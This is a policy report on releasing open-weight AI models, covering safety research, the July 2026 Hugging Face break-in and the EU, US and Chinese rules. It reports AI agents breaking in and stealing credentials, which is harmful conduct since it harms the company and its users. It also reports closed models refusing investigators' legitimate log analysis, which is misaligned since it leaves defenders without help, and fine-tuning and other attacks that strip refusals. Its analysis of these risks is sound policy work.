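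Open weights also let people train a model for a language or trade that its developer neglected. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, considers this especially important for poorer countries. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs. Most countries therefore can't train a large model, but they can adapt a small one. The results vary. For example, Airavata 7B, the model built for Indian users, scored poorly on safety.

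### Research that needs the weights

Researchers can test a closed model's answers through an ordinary API, but it returns only text and perhaps the probabilities of a few likely words. They usually need more access to find out why the model gives those answers. With the weights, they can record the model's internal activity and compare the patterns for harmful and harmless requests. They can then change that activity, or the weights themselves, and see whether the model still refuses.

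Qi and colleagues compared the full predictions of base and instruct models and showed that safety training acts mainly on the first few words of an answer. They needed open weights for this comparison, and developers of closed models rarely offer the base version.

Open release allows safety research that a customer of a closed service could not do. Nikkumbh and colleagues altered a model's weights at random to test whether random damage could explain why fine-tuning weakens refusals. Zhang and colleagues used a model's internal activity to choose better safety examples.

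Open weights also let research groups check one another's claims. Kuo and colleagues could show that the SEAM defence offered almost no protection, and Rosati and colleagues could dispute the findings on data filtering by experimenting on the same models. Anyone who doubts their results can test them too. If a provider retires a closed model, nobody outside the company can repeat the experiments on it.

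Weights alone aren't enough to repeat a model's training, which also takes the data and code. Lambert lists Marin among the few projects that publish all three.

All the models in these experiments had fewer than ten billion parameters. This weakens the research case for releasing models as capable as GLM-5.3, because researchers can learn a lot from models that give attackers little help. But researchers can't use a small model to learn how a highly capable agent behaves during a long task, or whether a safeguard that works at seven billion parameters also works at a trillion.

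A developer could let selected researchers study a large model on its own computers, but the developer would then choose who investigates its product. Hall reports a similar problem in computer security in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at the University of Cambridge, told Hall that some providers offer special access to researchers who study defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get.

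### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face by uploading a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's machines. They collected passwords and other credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The following week, OpenAI announced that the agents ran on its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol (Sherman 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*).

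According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's investigators first tried to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events with leading closed models through commercial APIs. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

Hugging Face then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Its AI agents reconstructed the timeline, traced which credentials the attackers had touched and separated real damage from decoys. The company estimates that this took hours instead of days. No attack data or credentials left its systems during the analysis.

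This is a clear case of an open model helping defenders when closed models would not, but it is only one case, and it comes from a company whose business depends on open models. Clem Delangue, its chief executive, told Forlini that open models let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission". The company's own account was more cautious, saying that the incident was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models and advising defenders to have a capable model ready on their own hardware before an attack.

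GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face because it will often work on attack code without evidence of who is asking, which is also why it worries governments.

Developers of closed models can give defenders access after vetting them in advance. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives approved organizations early use of its hacking models but not the weights, according to The Next Web. Organizations with early access to Mythos Preview found flaws using it, which shows that defenders can benefit greatly from a model without having its weights. But this helps only organizations the developer approves, and a small firm that hasn't applied before an attack is unlikely to get approval during one.

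### Could restricting open models make people less safe?

Gomes argues that restricting open models could reduce safety if governments offer nothing in their place, such as subsidized access to monitored services. People who wanted AI would turn to unapproved tools, foreign clouds or providers outside Western regulation, where authorities would see less of how people used it. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips despite US export controls. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% said their organizations suspected or had evidence that employees were using banned AI tools.

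Both examples show that people get around restrictions, but not that restricting weights would do more harm than good. People who run open models on their own machines are already unmonitored, so a restriction can't reduce oversight of them. The argument is stronger for companies that rent an open model from a regulated host and might move to an unregulated one.

Gomes also argues that restricting weights would miss the underlying weakness, because customers can fine-tune closed models too. This was true of at least one important closed model in 2023, when Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to remove the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo with only ten harmful examples and for less than $0.20.

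The provider of a fine-tuning service has defences that the publisher of a downloadable model lacks. It can inspect the customer's training examples, test the altered model before the customer uses it, filter the model's answers and close the customer's account. It can also control the training, for example by using Qi and colleagues' method of protecting the first few words of an answer. And it can decline to offer fine-tuning for its most capable models.

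Inspecting fine-tuning data has limits, because even harmless examples can damage a model's refusals. So Gomes is right that a rule covering only published weights would leave a real risk in place. The GPT-3.5 result doesn't show that this risk is equal to the risk from published weights, and it is too old to show how well fine-tuning services in 2026 resist attack.

Gomes proposes keeping weights available and building safeguards into AI chips, which could record large training runs in a tamper-proof way. Most of these safeguards would require new chips, so existing hardware would remain uncovered for years.

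### Do open models spread power?

Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks preventing concentrated power is the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article. If a few companies control the most capable AI, they can set prices, decide what customers may do with it and cut off their access. A company with its own copy of a model can switch hosting providers or host the model itself.

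Open release spreads control over the use of AI more than control over its production. Gomes cites an estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters, and China about 15%. A country that relies on models from Alibaba or Moonshot can keep the ones it has, but it can't make either company publish the next one. Licence terms can also change quickly, as they did when Chinese developers tightened licences in 2026.

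Distribution of open-weight models is also becoming more concentrated. In September 2026 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), promised that the site would remain open to every developer and would not require Nvidia's chips, but users would still depend on one company to keep that promise.

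### The dispute over American open models

Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3 in July 2026 led to a public dispute about whether the United States should restrict Chinese open models. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told Axios that these models were excellent and that Americans should be free to use them (*Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic*, 2026). On July 24, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and many other companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They conceded that modified models are hard to trace or recall, but argued that openness lets more people find faults and build safeguards. They also warned that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect.

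Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company statement that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He wrote that banning American businesses from using them would do nothing about attackers, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and increase competition in at least some uses.

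Amodei disagreed that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers. A sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence against it could take years. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, whether or not it publishes the weights. He therefore wants to keep advanced chips out of China, stop large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

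By September the dispute had widened to include whether the United States should build more open models of its own. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that if the United States held back, the world would be left to use Chinese models with weaker safeguards. He wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set performance and safety standards. He also expects China to accept shared safety rules more readily if they also bound American open models. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, similarly told Hall that restricting American developers was unlikely to keep comparable models from attackers elsewhere.

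A safer American model would give businesses a better choice, but attackers could still download a Chinese one. Hedlin's plan also relies on safeguards that users can't easily remove, which nobody has built yet. And if an American model were well ahead of every open Chinese one, releasing it would give attackers capabilities they couldn't get from existing open models.

Many of those involved have money at stake. Nvidia gains when many companies buy chips to run open models, and Lambert says it also wants to avoid depending on a few large customers who might design their own chips. Anthropic sells closed models, and critics quoted by The Next Web accuse it of protecting that business. OpenAI signed the letter, though it also earns its money from closed models.

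The American effort also depends heavily on Huang. When Huang resigned in November 2026, Lambert expected much of Nvidia's funding for open models to disappear. Orton (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* that Nvidia's board reinstated him on November 23.

### Disagreements that evidence could settle

Evidence could settle some of this dispute. Researchers could study whether a release helps attackers or defenders more by comparing how quickly organizations fix security flaws, and how often attackers exploit them, before and after the release. The answer may well differ between hacking and biology. Whether one country's restraint delays attackers depends on how soon developers elsewhere publish an equally capable model, which anyone can observe.

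Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only when they pose an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. Özcan and colleagues would release an advanced model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be managed. If tests can't establish whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, the essay's rule allows its release, while Özcan and colleagues' rule forbids it.

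People can also disagree about how much each benefit is worth. Someone could believe both Gladstein's account of what private AI does for dissidents and Amodei's warning about engineered viruses. They would still have to decide how much privacy to give up for a small reduction in the chance of a catastrophe.

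## What do developers and governments require before weights are published?

No law in force in the European Union or the United States makes a developer get permission before publishing a model's weights. The EU requires developers of the most powerful models to test them and reduce serious risks. California mainly requires developers to publish their safety plans and assessments. Beyond that, developers decide what to test, how long to wait and whether to publish the weights.

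### Choices between full release and none

A developer can give outsiders some access to a model without publishing its weights, or before doing so.

| Option | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted partners | Use of the model, usually without the weights | Anthropic's Mythos Preview |
| Hosted version first | An app or API with the developer's filters and monitoring | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 |
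| Delayed weights | The weights, after a period of testing | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 |
| Download for approved users | A copy of the weights after an application | Meta's first LLaMA |
| Smaller models only | The weights of a less capable model | Google's Gemma, while Gemini stays closed |

Casper and colleagues favor partial access as a first step because the developer can watch for unexpected uses and change its safeguards or plans while it still controls the model. This approach doesn't work once outsiders have copies of the weights. In February 2023 Meta gave LLaMA's weights only to researchers who applied, and about a week later someone posted them on a public forum.

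Publishing only smaller models doesn't help anyone who needs the strongest one. A developer might one day publish a large model without its dangerous abilities. Tse and colleagues describe attempts to confine selected abilities to separate modules during pre-training, so that the developer can withhold those modules. So far this has worked only at small scale.

Özcan and colleagues proposed in 2025 that developers open a model in tiers as evidence of its safety accumulates. They pointed out that, without a common standard, one company could freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

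### The GLM-5.3 delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, and held back the weights for about two weeks. The model is GLM-5.2 with more post-training. According to Z.ai's model card, its hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" during that training.

Z.ai first let vetted security partners try GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then opened wider access through its own services, and published the weights last. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organizations to register to use their most capable hacking models and have set no date for lifting the requirement, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

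Some outside groups tested GLM-5.3 before Z.ai announced it. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) lists Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security firms including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. Together with Z.ai, they found 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 software projects, including Android, Windows and macOS.

Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum* that the GLM-5.3 weights appeared on August 28. Noze gives August 25, possibly because Z.ai created the download page before opening it to the public. Noze had counted more than 94,000 downloads by September 2.

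It's hard to tell what the delay achieved. The Chinese technology site IT Home reported that Z.ai described the two weeks as a comprehensive safety evaluation, but the model card gives no results from it. The card has scores on 16 benchmarks. Three of them are about hacking, and none measures refusals, jailbreaks or resistance to fine-tuning. Cornelißen concludes that outsiders can't judge the delay's effect.

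The two-week delay probably did little to get flaws fixed. Even if software makers fixed 20% of their remaining flaws each month, about 90% would still be unfixed after two weeks. Z.ai's partners may have had longer to report the flaws they found before August 14, but everyone else had little time to prepare.

The delay was also too short for government testers. CAISI had finished assessing the earlier GLM-5.2 model 22 days after its release. It published its assessment of GLM-5.3 20 days after the weights came out, on September 17. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own assessment on October 30, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun. Both came too late to affect the decision to release the weights. If Z.ai had given CAISI the model on August 14 and waited a month, it might have had an independent assessment before publishing the weights.

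The delay also did not produce reliable safeguards. A month after release, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, a competitor, bypassed them in most attempts.

The delay may matter more as a precedent. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, as saying that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly justified delaying a weight release on safety grounds before. Concordia later wrote a risk framework with Z.ai, so it isn't disinterested, but Cornelißen also thought the postponement was the real news.

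### What developers say they test

Of the five companies compared here, OpenAI has described the most demanding test, in which it fine-tuned gpt-oss for harmful tasks before release. An internal safety group reviewed the results and concluded that the altered model didn't reach the "High" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. The group also concluded that releasing gpt-oss wouldn't significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

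Google tests Gemma mainly for harmful content. When it launched Gemma 3 in March 2025, Google said it had run extra tests of whether the model could help people make harmful substances, because the model was better at science, and that these tests indicated low risk. Google's Frontier Safety Framework recommends stronger protection against theft of a model's weights as the model reaches certain dangerous abilities. Publishing the weights would make that protection pointless, so the framework implies a limit on what Google can release openly.

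In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta went further and said it would not release a model it rated "high" risk and would stop developing one it rated "critical". Two months later it published Llama 4 without a public assessment against the framework, as Özcan and colleagues noted, and the framework didn't commit it to publish one. Meta has since written a new policy, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which Tse and colleagues cite as an example of developers admitting that methods for monitoring models after release are still immature.

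As of July 2025, Mistral had published only a framework for moderating what users type, with no tests of dangerous abilities, according to Özcan and colleagues. This finding may be out of date, since it predates the trillion-parameter model Mistral released in October 2026. Mistral, OpenAI and Google have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits them to detailed testing of any model that the EU classes as a systemic risk. Meta refused to sign.

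Z.ai has published the results of its hacking benchmarks for GLM-5.3 but not of its safety evaluation, so readers cannot tell how much effort Z.ai's partners needed to make the model misbehave.

### Where would a risk framework stop a release?

The Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework, which Concordia and Z.ai published in November 2026, is the most detailed attempt so far to turn these decisions into a procedure. It is voluntary, has six stages, and covers only models near the frontier in a dangerous field.

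The first step is to identify the risks. Tse and colleagues include deliberate misuse and accidents, such as a flaw in one base model spreading to many products. They leave out loss of control, in which an AI acts against its operators' wishes, because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. That omission is open to question because a developer can shut down a misbehaving closed model but not a downloaded one.

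In the second stage, the developer sets thresholds called "red lines", which are unacceptable outcomes in areas such as hacking and biological weapons, and "yellow lines", which are early warnings. The developer considers where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society could withstand the harm. It should judge the model by what a well-resourced attacker could make it do through fine-tuning. An open-weight model therefore crosses a line at a lower level of ability than a closed one. The framework gives no numbers for weighing the four factors, so two developers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

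The third stage is analysis. The developer attacks its own model by fine-tuning it and altering its weights, and gives auditors full access to its internals. It also compares the model with existing ones to find the marginal risk of releasing it. A model that exceeds the best closed models needs the most intensive testing and an outside audit. One that matches them needs standard tests, and one well below them needs only simple checks.

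The fourth stage, evaluation, is where a release can stop. The developer puts the model in one of three zones:

- **Green:** the developer may publish the weights, provided the risk is broadly acceptable even for copies that someone has maliciously fine-tuned.
- **Yellow:** the developer may offer only restricted or staged access, such as a hosted version or access for vetted researchers.
- **Red:** the developer suspends the release and evaluates the model again.

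The fifth stage is mitigation, which a developer can use to move a model into a safer zone. Tse and colleagues favor measures that work before release, especially filtering the training data, because most others are lost once the developer no longer controls the model. They also want sites that distribute models to check users' identities and monitor how they use the models. The sixth stage, governance, covers committees, audits, emergency plans and the duties of companies that modify or host the model.

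Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release but don't say which zone it belonged in. Fully publishing its weights would have required a green rating, so Z.ai would have had to conclude that even a copy with its refusals removed posed a broadly acceptable risk. Anthropic tested such a copy, which cooperated with every simulated attack. Z.ai could still argue that the added risk was small because attackers had other tools, but nobody could check that comparison unless Z.ai published it.

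The framework also recommends reviewing successive releases together to catch cumulative increases in risk that marginal-risk tests can miss. But each developer rates its own models, and nobody is required to act on a red rating.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. Developers who put a model on the European market before that date have until August 2, 2027, to comply.

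The Act requires most developers who supply models, known as providers, to keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on their models. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. A provider of an open-source model is exempt from these three duties if the licence lets people freely use, change and share the model, and if the weights and information about the model's architecture and use are public. It must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data.

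The European Commission, which enforces the EU AI Act's rules for these models, said in July 2025 guidelines that a model doesn't qualify for the Act's open-source exemptions if its licence bans commercial use or imposes conditions above a certain number of users. Gemma 4 should qualify under its Apache 2.0 licence, but Kimi K3 probably doesn't, because large hosts need a separate agreement with Moonshot.

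The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose abilities are among the most advanced and could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Publishing the weights gives outsiders some of the information that the documentation would provide, which justifies exempting ordinary models, but it does not make a dangerous model less dangerous. According to the Act's preamble, early notice is especially useful for open-source models because measures to bring them into compliance may be harder to carry out after release.

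Providers of systemic-risk models must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that they will. They must test the models, including with simulated attacks, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Under the code of practice, the duty to protect the weights ends when the developer publishes them, so a systemic-risk model can have open weights. The code also calls for safeguards that can withstand attacks such as hostile fine-tuning, given how the developer plans to release the model. No developer has shown that it can meet that standard with open weights, except perhaps by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model.

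A company that fine-tunes someone else's model can become a provider too. According to Tse and colleagues, the general test is whether the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk change significantly. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company usually becomes a provider if its fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. Its duties then cover only its own changes. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk.

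Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and require providers to reduce risks. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Such an order could stop a company from hosting an open-weight model or offering new downloads, but it couldn't retrieve copies people had already downloaded.

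### The United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. Most of its duties apply only to those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, a summary of their risk assessment. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury.

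SB 53 covers open weights but doesn't restrict them. It applies when a developer makes a model available for others to use, modify or copy, which includes offering it for download. Giving a model to outside testers before release doesn't trigger the publication duties.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It imposes similar duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which could have blocked an open release. Later amendments removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It adds yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

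California's threshold probably misses GLM-5.3. A common estimate of the number of operations *C* needed for pre-training is:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

*N* is the number of active parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. GLM-5.3 has 40 billion active parameters, so it would reach 10²⁶ operations after about 417 trillion tokens, far more than developers usually train on. It would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ after about 42 trillion, which is more realistic. The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, which Z.ai used heavily. Even so, security agencies in several countries can be worried about a model that falls outside a law because the law uses computing power as its measure of danger.

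No U.S. federal law specifically governs the release of open weights. A 2023 order by President Biden set safety and reporting requirements for advanced models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. That July, his administration's AI Action Plan encouraged open models. Axios reported that by August 2026 the administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate them.

Three major bills on frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026, but none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that all three would let the government block dangerous models, and that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. Even if such a rule treated open and closed models alike, it would matter more for open ones, because a regulator that approved a closed model by mistake could still have it withdrawn.

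### China

China's 2023 interim rules on generative AI apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues found that the rules focus more on illegal content, intellectual property and users' rights than on testing for unexpected abilities. The rules regulate services offered to the public in China, so they apply more directly to a chatbot than to model weights that a foreign company downloads.

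Guidance on open models has since become more specific. TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, it recommends that model developers and open-source communities agree on shared rules, tell users about risks and their own security duties, and specify prohibited uses. As they describe it, the framework doesn't include an approval process for publishing weights.

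### What a small firm and a large laboratory must do

Suppose the hotel-software company in Lyon fine-tunes Gemma 4 31B on 50 million tokens of guests' questions and answers. By the formula above, this takes about 9.3 × 10¹⁸ operations. Even the Commission's lower fallback limit is about 3,600 times as high, so the company doesn't become a provider of a general-purpose model. It would have to train on roughly 180 billion tokens to reach that limit. The company must still:

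- tell guests that they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious
- have a legal basis under EU privacy law for training on guests' personal data
- include Gemma's licence and notices if it gives copies of the model to hotels.

The American state laws on frontier developers don't apply to the company. No law requires it to repeat its safety tests after fine-tuning, though skipping them would be careless. If the company later sold a tool for screening hotels' job applicants, the EU would class the tool as high-risk, and the company would have much heavier duties once those rules take effect.

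Now suppose a laboratory in California with $2 billion in yearly revenue trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and wants to publish the weights worldwide in February 2027. It must:

- notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the EU threshold, or of knowing that it will
- test the model, including with simulated attacks, and reduce the systemic risks it finds
- prepare the full technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of its training data, since the open-source exemption no longer applies
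- publish its safety framework and, by the time of release, the summary of its risk assessment that California requires
- report serious incidents to the EU, California and New York.

The last duty will be the hardest to carry out, because the laboratory will learn of an incident involving a downloaded copy only if a victim, a researcher or the police trace it to the model.
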